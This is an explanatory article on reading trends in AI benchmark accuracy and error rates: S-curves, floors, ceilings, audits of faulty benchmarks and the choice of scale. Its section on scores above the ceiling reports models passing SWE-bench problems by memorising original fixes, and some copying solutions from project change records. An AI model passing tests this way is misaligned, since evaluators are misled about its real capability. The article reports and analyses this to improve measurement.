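# Reading trends in accuracy, error rates and other bounded AI metrics

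## Why steady improvement produces a curve that flattens

Researchers track AI progress mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually an accuracy, the share of questions a system gets right, or an error rate, the share it gets wrong. A system with an accuracy of 88% has an error rate of 12%. Both are bounded metrics, meaning they have a fixed minimum and maximum, here 0% and 100%.

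The limits that matter in practice often lie inside that range. A system that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice test will score about 25%, and errors in a test can hold scores below 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) make both points in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. A test's floor is the lowest score it gives in practice, such as the score from random guessing, and its ceiling is the highest score a faultless system could honestly earn.

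People can't directly observe capability, the underlying ability a test is supposed to measure, so they infer it from scores. Because of how tests are put together, equal gains in capability don't always add the same number of percentage points to a score, which makes the inference harder.

### From a spread of difficulties to an S-shaped curve

A hypothetical test has 1,000 questions and is scored from 0% to 100%. Each question's difficulty is measured on the same scale as a system's capability, and the system passes every question whose difficulty is below its capability. A few questions are very easy, a few are very hard, and most are in between. The system's capability starts three units below the middle difficulty and rises by one unit every year.

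| Year | Capability | Questions newly passed | Total passed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | – | 47 | 5% |
| 1 | −2 | 72 | 119 | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | 150 | 269 | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 231 | 500 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 231 | 731 | 73% |
| 5 | 2 | 150 | 881 | 88% |
| 6 | 3 | 72 | 953 | 95% |
| 7 | 4 | 29 | 982 | 98% |
| 8 | 5 | 11 | 993 | 99% |

The yearly gain rises to 23 percentage points and then falls to 1, although capability grows at the same pace throughout. Each one-unit increase in capability lets the system answer another band of questions. The two middle bands hold 231 questions each, while the band between 4 and 5 holds 11. After year 8 only seven questions remain, so further improvement can add at most seven correct answers.

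Plotted against time, these scores trace a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is slow at first, steep in the middle and flat at the top. This one is the logistic curve, with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−c)),

where c is capability minus the difficulty at the middle of the test. Its steepness at a score of p is p(1 − p). At 50%, a small gain in capability therefore earns points at a rate of 25 per unit. At 95% the rate is below 5 points per unit, and at 99% it is about 1.

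Inverting the formula converts a score p back into capability, which equals the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A system that scores 73% gets about 2.7 questions right for each one it gets wrong, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, the capability in the table for year 4. Capability in the example is therefore measured in logits, and each year's gain of one logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72, raising them from 1:20 at the start to almost 150:1 at the end. This conversion needs precise scores near the top of the scale. A published "99%" could mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, or from 4.2 to 5.3 logits, so rounding can hide more than a year of the example's progress.

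The shape of the curve depends on how the difficulties are spread. Any spread with a single hump gives some kind of S. If the difficulties were spread evenly between two limits, the score would climb in a straight line and then stop rising. If half the questions instead cluster around a difficulty of −2 and half around +4, with each cluster as wide as the whole test was before, the same steady rise in capability gives scores of 13, 25, 37, 45, 50, 55, 63, 75 and 87%. Progress seems to stall near 50% and then pick up again because of the mix of questions on the test.

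The sharp line between passed and failed questions is also a simplification. Real systems have some chance of success on most questions, and that chance rises as capability passes the difficulty, which also produces an S-shaped curve. Even if all 1,000 questions had the same difficulty, the average scores would exactly match those in the table if the chance of success on each question followed the logistic curve. Readers therefore can't tell from a test's overall score how much of the curve's width comes from varied questions and how much from inconsistent answers.

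Ho and colleagues use a general version of the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. If the tasks vary less in difficulty, α is larger and the score rises faster through the middle of its range. Doubling α in the worked example cuts the time the score takes to rise from 12% to 88% from four years to two. The sigmoid is an assumption. Ho and colleagues started from the idea that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to capability unless the test is too easy or too hard, and they chose a smooth curve to join those cases.

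At both flat ends of the curve, systems with different abilities get about the same score. Their paper gives an example from each end. At the bottom, OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. At the top, the later models o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, a much easier benchmark. In a plain-language account of the same method, Epoch AI points out that models improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle of the curve, the only region where a single test can compare them.

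Esposito and Zhang formalize this in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). In their model, a question separates the leading systems best when its difficulty equals their capability, and less well when it is easier or harder. As capability rises, the easy questions stop being useful first, so the test's remaining information is concentrated in the hard ones. They also expect a long tail of very hard questions, which would make the curve approach its ceiling more slowly than in the table. The model assumes that a question's usefulness peaks where difficulty equals capability, so it clarifies the mechanism but does not test it.

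A test is saturated when scores lie so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites work by Akhtar and colleagues, who found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks for language models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that a benchmark's age and the size of its question set predict saturation most consistently. It suggests that saturation more often reflects a loss of separation among the top models than complete mastery of the task.

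There is some direct evidence that models whose scores have converged can still differ in ways that matter on harder tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* compared models' written answers, rather than their scores, on questions they had already solved. A language model judged the answers in pairs, and predictions of performance on harder tasks based on its judgements had less than a fifth of the error of predictions based on accuracy alone. The methods did not hold up under every change in the kind of task, so they are promising but not yet ready to replace the score.

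### Why a short stretch does not reveal the form

An S-curve is easy to mistake for another kind of curve when only part of it is visible. In the first years of the worked example, the score looks exponential, rising from 5% to 12% to 27% and more than doubling each time. If that continued, the next two scores would be about 60% and well above 100%, but they are actually 50% and 73%.

An observer who arrives a little later sees 27, 50 and 73%, a straight line with a slope of 23 points a year. Extending the line gives 96% the next year and 119% the year after. Someone who arrives later still sees 88, 95, 98 and 99%, which resembles a logarithmic curve, the standard picture of diminishing returns. The resemblance is loose, because a true logarithm keeps rising without limit and its gains shrink more slowly than these. All three observers have accurate data from the same process, which moved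 at a constant pace throughout.

Longer records don't remove the problem altogether. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve (an S whose upper half is more drawn out than its lower half) to the best scores on major benchmarks between 2020 and 2025. It chooses among them using a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Benchmarks passed 90% at different dates, so in the same year one test can be in the steep middle of its curve and another on the flat top. The paper describes a steady rise on every major benchmark, but the fitted series is the best score so far, which can't fall.

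The same ambiguity arises for measures with no upper limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR fitted an exponential trend to these estimates. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid model, which matches the data much better than the two other forms the paper compares within its own framework. METR's curve forecasts ever faster growth, while the sigmoid levels off soon after the data end. The paper acknowledges that its comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous, because the sigmoid model has more parameters. More fundamentally, the lower part of a sigmoid is almost an exponential, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence about when the curve will bend, or whether it will.

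### Image recognition and a withdrawn claim

The writer Sarah Constantin encountered this problem in January 2017, when her post *Performance Trends in AI* collected results from games, speech, translation and images to see how much deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had improved performance. For images she relied largely on ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs labelled photographs. Accuracy had jumped in 2012, when a deep network first won, and had then levelled off. She described the gains as flattening out, though she also thought that accuracy might plausibly follow an S-curve and that image recognition might be nearly solved.

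She later added a correction at the top of the post, saying it had been wrong to claim that image recognition was slowing down. She explained that gains in accuracy must shrink as accuracy nears 100%. Measured by the negative logarithm of the error rate, ImageNet results had improved "roughly linearly over 2010-2016", apart from the jump in 2012.

The logarithm helps because it turns equal proportional cuts in error into equal steps. If a system starts with a 50% error rate and halves it every year, its accuracy goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and then 93.75%. Each gain is half the size of the last, but −ln(error) rises by 0.69 every year. Near the top of a sigmoid, −ln(error) is close to the logit. At 95% accuracy, −ln(error) is 3.00 and the logit is 2.94. The gap is larger at 50% accuracy, where −ln(error) is 0.69 and the logit is 0, which is one reason the choice of transformation needs separate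 treatment.

The contest's records can be used to check this. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists the best entries in the main classification contest up to 2014, and Birchfield's lecture notes, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), give the winning error rates for 2015 and 2017. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and the judges counted an error only if all five were wrong.

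| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy (points) | Cut in errors | −ln(error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | – | – | 1.27 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 2.4 | 9% | 1.35 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 9.4 | 36% | 1.81 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 88.3% | 4.7 | 29% | 2.15 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 5.0 | 43% | 2.70 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 96.4% | 3.1 | 47% | 3.33 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.8% | 1.3 (two years) | 37% (two years) | 3.79 |

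The figures from 2012 to 2015 support the correction. The yearly gain in accuracy fell from 9.4 points to 3.1, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 removed a larger share of the remaining errors than the winner of 2012 had. However, "roughly linearly" is a loose description of the whole series. Errors fell 37% between 2015 and 2017, or about 21% a year, which is less than half the rate of 2015, so the slowdown at the end remains even on a logarithmic scale.

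The correction removes one bad argument for a slowdown, but it doesn't show that progress kept its pace on every image test in Constantin's post. On MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, she put the best error rates of 1998 at 0.7 to 0.8%. They roughly halved to 0.4% within five years, then took about fifteen more to halve again, to 0.21%, which is a slowdown on the logarithmic scale as well as on the raw one. When she plotted six image-recognition datasets in the new way, MNIST was the possible exception to the upward trend.

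*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers the same contest with an even shorter record. AlexNet, the deep network that won in 2012, can be compared with only two earlier contests. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". It doubts that raw error falls in a straight line, because cutting error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The size of AlexNet's jump depends on the scale used. It equals three years of earlier progress on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal.

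These figures are historical and don't show how fast image recognition is improving in 2026, but the same mistake is easy to make with any score that has started to flatten.

### Three causes of a flat curve

A curve can flatten because the metric has a bound, because the test has faults, or because progress has slowed. In February 2026, OpenAI examined this question for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must repair real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining failures could have come from the models or from the dataset. OpenAI's reviewers audited 138 problems that models often failed and found material faults in 59.4% of them.

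Faults in a test can look much like a slowdown in progress. If one question in ten in the worked example, at every level of difficulty, had a wrong answer key, so that no correct answer could earn the mark, the scores from year 4 onward would be 66, 79, 86, 88 and 89%. Capability would still be rising by one logit a year. But an analyst who converted the scores to logits, believing that 100% was attainable, would find yearly gains of 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and conclude that progress had nearly stopped. A real slowdown of that size, measured with a faultless test, would give the same five scores.

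Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four broader measures of capability, including an index that combines many benchmarks, with a straight-line trend fitted to data from 2023 onward. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A single benchmark that levelled off in those years is therefore poor evidence of a general slowdown, although progress on the skill it tests may still have slowed.

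## Finding the real floor and ceiling of a test

The worked example in the previous section used limits of 0% and 100%, but few real tests have those limits. Guessing raises the floor, while wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and faulty graders lower the ceiling. An analyst who converts scores to logits with the wrong limits will misjudge the distance between two scores, and near the ceiling this mistake can make a slowdown look like an acceleration.

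### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test with k options, a system that guesses at random scores 1/k on average. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

score = q + (1 − q)/k.

Solving for q gives (score − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), so a score of 62.5% on a four-option test corresponds to knowing half the answers. A more general version allows for a lowered ceiling too:

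rescaled score = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

The result is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling.

Epoch AI used this formula in its study of whether AI progress had sped up. One of its four measures came from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and is scored on how accurately the code classifies data. Epoch took the guessing rates and highest attainable scores from the benchmark, rescaled the results, and set anything below the guessing rate to zero. That last step is sensible because a model can't have less than zero skill, but it removes any difference between models that score below chance.

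The floor matters most at low scores. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 35% is a gain of 0.23 logits if the analyst ignores guessing. If scores are rescaled so that 25% becomes 0% and 100% stays the same, the rise is from 6.7% to 13.3%, a gain of 0.77 logits. The correction hardly changes gains near the top. A rise from 88% to 91% is a gain of 0.32 logits with a floor of zero and 0.33 with a floor of 25%.

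The assumption that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer is only an approximation. A model that never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options will score 50%, which the formula converts to 33%. Test makers can avoid most of this problem by asking open-ended questions. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes problems whose answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being correct and the test's floor is close to zero.

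A lenient grader also gives a system marks it doesn't deserve, and you can't estimate how many from the number of answer options. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a check on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test introduced above. METR had four maintainers of three software projects in the test review AI-written patches alongside the original human fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the automatic tests. Some of those rejections may reflect a project's style standards rather than a patch that fails to work, so they are not a direct count of grading errors.

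### How the assumed ceiling can reverse a trend

A test's ceiling can be higher than 100% minus the share of flawed questions, because a faultless system may still get some of those questions marked right. Suppose 8% of the questions have a wrong answer key, and another 4% have two defensible answers, of which the key accepts only one. A faultless system would be marked wrong on all of the first group and about half of the second, so the ceiling is about 90% rather than 88%.

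Putting the rescaled score into the logit formula gives

logit = ln((score − floor)/(ceiling − score)).

The distance to the ceiling is in the denominator, so small errors in the ceiling have large effects on the logits of high scores. Three successive models might score 88%, 91% and 93% on a test with a floor of zero. The table gives their logits under three assumptions about the ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | Logit at 88% | Logit at 91% | Logit at 93% | First gain | Second gain |
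| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.99 | 2.31 | 2.59 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 96.6% | 2.33 | 2.79 | 3.25 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 94% | 2.69 | 3.41 | 4.53 | 0.73 | 1.12 |

With a ceiling of 100%, the three models fall short by 12, 9 and 7 points, so the second model removes 25% of the shortfall and the third removes about 22% of what is left. With a ceiling of 94%, the shortfalls are 6, 3 and 1 points, so the second model removes half and the third removes two thirds of what is left. The same scores therefore show progress slowing slightly if the ceiling is 100% and speeding up if it is 94%.

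The two gains are equal if the ceiling is about 96.6%. To decide which way the trend bent, an analyst would therefore need to know whether faults in the test would make a perfect system lose more or less than 3.4% of the marks. If that is unclear from the evidence, it is better to give the result for several plausible ceilings than to pick one.

### Checking the questions

The most direct way to estimate a ceiling is to examine the questions and their answers. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. The ImageNet contest winners could still get below a 6% error rate because the rules let a program submit five labels per photograph, which gave it several chances to match a doubtful label.

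Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, did the same for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of its questions contained errors, which implies a ceiling of about 93.5%, or somewhat higher if a perfect system would still get credit on some of the flawed questions. The error rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined were faulty, so the ceiling for the whole test would be far too high for that subject.

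Another response is to repair the test. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, removed wrong labels and ambiguity from questions in fifteen existing benchmarks and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. A cleaned test should have a ceiling close to 100%, so the remaining errors are the models' own. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school mathematics problems.

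### The two SWE-bench audits

Programming benchmarks are harder to check because a question can have many correct answers. Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source project. A program runs two sets of tests on the model's patch: tests that failed before the original human fix, and tests of whether the rest of the software still works. The model never sees these tests, which were written to check one particular fix, so a different but equally good fix may fail them.

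OpenAI had already tried to remove such problems when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. For the February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model on those 500 problems 64 times and picked out the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked every fault they reported.

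The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was tests that required details of the original fix. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution with any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three separate bugs, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults, which brings the total to the 59.4% mentioned in the previous section.

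The engineers' figure of 59.4% applies only to the problems they audited, and amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of all 500. The audited problems were not a random sample but ones that a model often failed. Because a test that rejects correct solutions causes models to fail, such a selection will contain far more than its share of faulty tests. If 59.4% of the whole test were faulty, the ceiling would be near 41%, about half the score that models had already reached.

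If the other 362 problems were sound and all 82 faulty ones were impossible, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score in February 2026, 80.9%, would then have been less than 3 points below the ceiling, rather than 19 points below a ceiling of 100%. The true ceiling could be lower, because nobody audited the other 362 problems, although o3's consistent success on them makes overly strict tests unlikely there. It could also be higher, because OpenAI described the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a system might sometimes pass the ones that are only difficult.

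Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* was an earlier and more favourable review. It called the error rate "relatively low", and Epoch's researchers put it at between 5% and 10%. Epoch now labels the test "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, and uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own computers. The choice of denominator also affects the ceiling. If 16 of the 500 problems could not run properly and an evaluator counted them as failures, they alone would lower the ceiling by 3.2 points.

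OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced the test as a harder and more varied successor, designed to reduce the chance that models had already seen the code. The leading models scored considerably lower on it at first. The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its report on a July 2026 audit.

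For that audit, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task several times, running its tests and inspecting the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before seeing the agents' analysis. The first review classed 200 tasks as broken and the second 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks in the test were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

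The table puts the audits on a common footing, along with the FrontierMath review discussed below.

| Test and review | Problems reviewed closely | Found faulty | Share of those reviewed | Share of whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% of 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% of 731 |
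| FrontierMath, first version | 350 | 147 | 42% | 42% of 350 |

As a share of the whole test, SWE-bench Pro has about twice as many known faults as SWE-bench Verified, although the headline figures of 30% for Pro and 59.4% for Verified make Verified look worse.

Some of the faults make a task easier, so even a 30% fault rate doesn't directly imply a ceiling of 70%. OpenAI's count includes tasks whose tests check too little and can pass an incomplete fix, but a faultless system would still pass those tasks. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Subtracting those tasks leaves about 25% and 23% respectively, which puts the ceiling at roughly 75% to 77%.

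That also narrows an apparent disagreement between auditors. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, independently checked the entire set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. The top of that range is close to OpenAI's figures once the overly easy tasks are excluded. The bottom would put the ceiling at 85%, so the auditors still differ by up to ten points.

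### The correction of FrontierMath

The history of FrontierMath shows how much an audit depends on what its reviewers can notice. Mathematicians reviewed every problem before the 2024 launch. Besiroglu and colleagues then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A random sample avoids the selection problem described above, and the result implied a ceiling near 95%.

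In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers checked them, the final count was higher, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The first reviewers' sampling was sound, but they missed most of the errors. An audited error rate is therefore better treated as a minimum, at least until different reviewers have looked for the same faults.

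Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores "across the board" and left the rankings of models much as they were, as one would expect if the old answer keys had marked correct answers wrong for all models alike. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which covers the hardest group of problems, includes a small example. In January 2026, Epoch repaired the grader for one problem, reassessed existing answers, and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The private set has 48 problems, so the repair raised the score of each of these five models by about 2 percentage points.

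The June correction had a larger effect. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws partly on secondary leaderboards, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the hardest problems before the correction and 72.5% after it. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in this group, so the old ceiling was about 62%, and the rescaling formula would have predicted a corrected score of only 57% (35 divided by 62). The formula assumes that the faulty problems were about as hard as the sound ones, which may be untrue, and the two scores come from different runs with wide margins of error. Running the models again on the corrected test is more reliable than rescaling the old scores.

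### Fitting the ceiling to past scores

Audits are expensive, so some analysts estimate the ceiling from the scores themselves. They fit an S-curve whose upper limit is free to vary:

score at time t = A + (L − A)/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here A is the lower limit, k is the steepness and t₀ is the date of the midpoint. L is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches but never reaches. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, introduced in the previous section, fits curves to five benchmarks. It chooses between the curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower values are better.

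| Benchmark | Data points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Asymptote of the chosen curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (straight line) |
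| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (straight line) |

The estimated ceiling of 94% for MMLU is close to the 93.5% implied by the audit of its questions. However, the same procedure gives an impossible 104% for HumanEval and no ceiling for two of the tests, so the agreement on MMLU may be partly luck.

Seven or eight points are too few to estimate four parameters reliably. On MMLU, the logistic curve's AIC is only 1.1 units better than the straight line's. This means the straight line, which has no asymptote, has e^(−1.1/2), or 58%, as much support as the logistic. A standard correction for small samples adds 2m(m + 1)/(n − m − 1) to the AIC, where m is the number of parameters and n the number of points. Counting only the parameters of the curves themselves, this adds 20 to the logistic on MMLU and 3 to the straight line, which makes the straight line the preferred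 model. The evidence of a bend is stronger on GPQA Diamond, where the logistic is still better by about 2 units after the correction. But the Gompertz curve fits those scores almost as well, and it can imply a different ceiling because it approaches its limit more slowly.

The shape of the curve also makes L hard to estimate, because only scores near the top carry much information about it. In the previous section's worked example, the first five scores were 5, 12, 27, 50 and 73%, and the true ceiling was 100%. Logistic curves with asymptotes of 90% and 110% can both pass within two percentage points of all five scores. L can be estimated well only once the test is nearly saturated.

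Even with more data, it would be unclear whether the test is faulty or progress has really slowed, because both can flatten the scores in the same way. An analyst who treats the asymptote as the test's ceiling is assuming that the test is at fault, so they can't use the rescaled scores as evidence against a slowdown.

A related method extrapolates over repeated attempts instead of over time. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many problems GPT-5 would solve at least once if it had many tries at each. The gains from extra attempts were shrinking, which suggested a limit below 50%. Epoch then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them. Pooling the results of all available models raised the estimated limit to just under 70%. These limits applied to the models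 of that time on the uncorrected test. Some of the problems they never solved may have had wrong answer keys, in which case correct answers would have been marked wrong.

### Scores above the ceiling

If a model scores above the estimated ceiling for a faultless system, either the estimate is too low or the model passed some problems without properly solving them. Memorisation is an obvious possible cause. A model that saw the original fix during training can reproduce a function name that the tests require but the problem never mentions, and so pass where a good programmer would fail.

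SWE-bench Verified provides direct evidence of this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

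Later scores appear to be well above the audited ceiling. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), a website that compiles results from other sites, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95% in June 2026. If that unconfirmed figure and the 83.6% ceiling are both right, the model passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty problems. That would be hard to do by guessing what the tests required, although a model that knows a project's naming habits might guess some correctly.

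The evidence of memorisation is weaker for SWE-bench Pro. Its best score of 80.3% is above a ceiling of 75% to 77%, but below the most favourable independent estimate of 85%. OpenAI's earlier probes had also found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on this test, and no model reproduced a complete original fix. Copying may also have raised the scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A developer can prevent such copying by removing the records, whereas a memorised answer stays in the model.

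A more direct check for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions its developer has with its scores on problems whose solutions the developer has never had. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of it, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. In the three easier tiers, OpenAI has all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the other 53. In the hardest tier, Epoch withholds 20 of the 48 problems entirely, and the model did better on these, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of the 28 that OpenAI has. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few held-back problems, only a very large advantage from memorised answers would have shown up.

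## Choosing a scale for the vertical axis

After establishing the floor and ceiling, an analyst still has to decide what to plot. If the best score on a test rises from 50% to 60% and, some years later, from 90% to 95%, the scale determines which rise is larger.

| Scale | Formula | 50% to 60% | 90% to 95% | Larger rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | p | 10 points | 5 points | 50% to 60% |
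| Log error, in halvings | −log₂(1 − p) | 0.32 | 1.00 | 90% to 95% |
| Odds | p/(1 − p) | 0.5 | 10 | 90% to 95% |
| Logit | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.41 | 0.75 | 90% to 95% |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.25 | 0.36 | 90% to 95% |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 50% to 60%, barely |
| Negative log accuracy | −ln(p) | 0.18 | 0.05 | 50% to 60% |

Here p is the score as a fraction, after any correction for guessing or faulty questions. Negative log accuracy falls as the score improves, so its row shows the size of the decrease.

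Every figure in the table is correct, so the analyst needs some other reason to choose a scale, and it should come from how people use the system or how the test was built. On 1,000 tasks, going from 50% to 60% removes 100 errors and going from 90% to 95% removes 50. If each error costs $10 to fix, the savings are $1,000 and $500, and the raw score is the natural scale. An operator might instead care about the average number of tasks between errors, which grows from 2 to 2.5 in the first case and from 10 to 20 in the second. That is a reason to use log error. Someone trying to infer capability from the score needs a view on how difficulty is distributed across the questions. The analyst has to settle on a reason before reading the trend, because the trend will look different on each scale.

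### Raw score, log error and odds

On the raw scale, equal steps represent equal numbers of extra correct answers. The trend is a straight line when a system gains the same number of correct answers every year, as it would if its capability rose steadily and the questions were evenly spread in difficulty. The scale can show scores of exactly 0% or 100%, and the size of a gain in points doesn't depend on where the ceiling is. Its weakness is that a rising straight line will pass 100% if extended far enough.

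Constantin used log error, −ln(1 − p), to correct her claim about ImageNet. Dividing it by ln 2, or 0.69, converts it to halvings, the unit in the table. On this scale, a trend is a straight line if the same share of the remaining errors is removed each year, for example if a developer fixes a third of them annually. Log error is infinite at a score of 100%, and close to the ceiling it is as sensitive to faults in the test as the logit is. If the true ceiling is 96%, the rise from 90% to 95% is 2.6 halvings rather than 1.

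Log error also works badly when accuracy is low. A model that goes from 1% to 2% accuracy has doubled its correct answers but cut its errors by only about 1%, or 0.015 halvings. On a hard new test where most models score a few percent, a chart of log error will look almost flat.

The odds, p/(1 − p), are the number of successes per failure. Each unit on an odds axis is one more success per failure, and a trend is a straight line if the odds rise at a constant rate. Odds are zero at a score of 0% but infinite at 100%. They also stretch the top of the range so much that earlier progress becomes invisible. A rise from 99% to 99.5% adds 100 to the odds, while the entire rise from 0% to 99% adds only 99.

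Odds are the natural unit in the Bradley–Terry model of contests, which gives each player a strength and sets the odds that A beats B equal to the ratio of their strengths. The Elo ratings used in chess are logarithms of these strengths, multiplied by 400 and shifted. In the discussion under *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post about AI agents, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the ratio is the more natural quantity and that the constants in Elo are arbitrary. A straight line in Elo is exponential growth in strength, so even in chess somebody has to decide whether "steady" progress means linear growth in Elo or in strength.

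### Logit and probit

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so equal steps on a logit axis multiply the odds by a constant factor. The first section's worked example is a straight line on this axis because the single-peaked distribution of its difficulties matches the logistic curve.

The near-agreement between the logit and log error at high scores, mentioned in the first section, follows from an identity:

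ln(p/(1 − p)) = −ln(1 − p) + ln(p).

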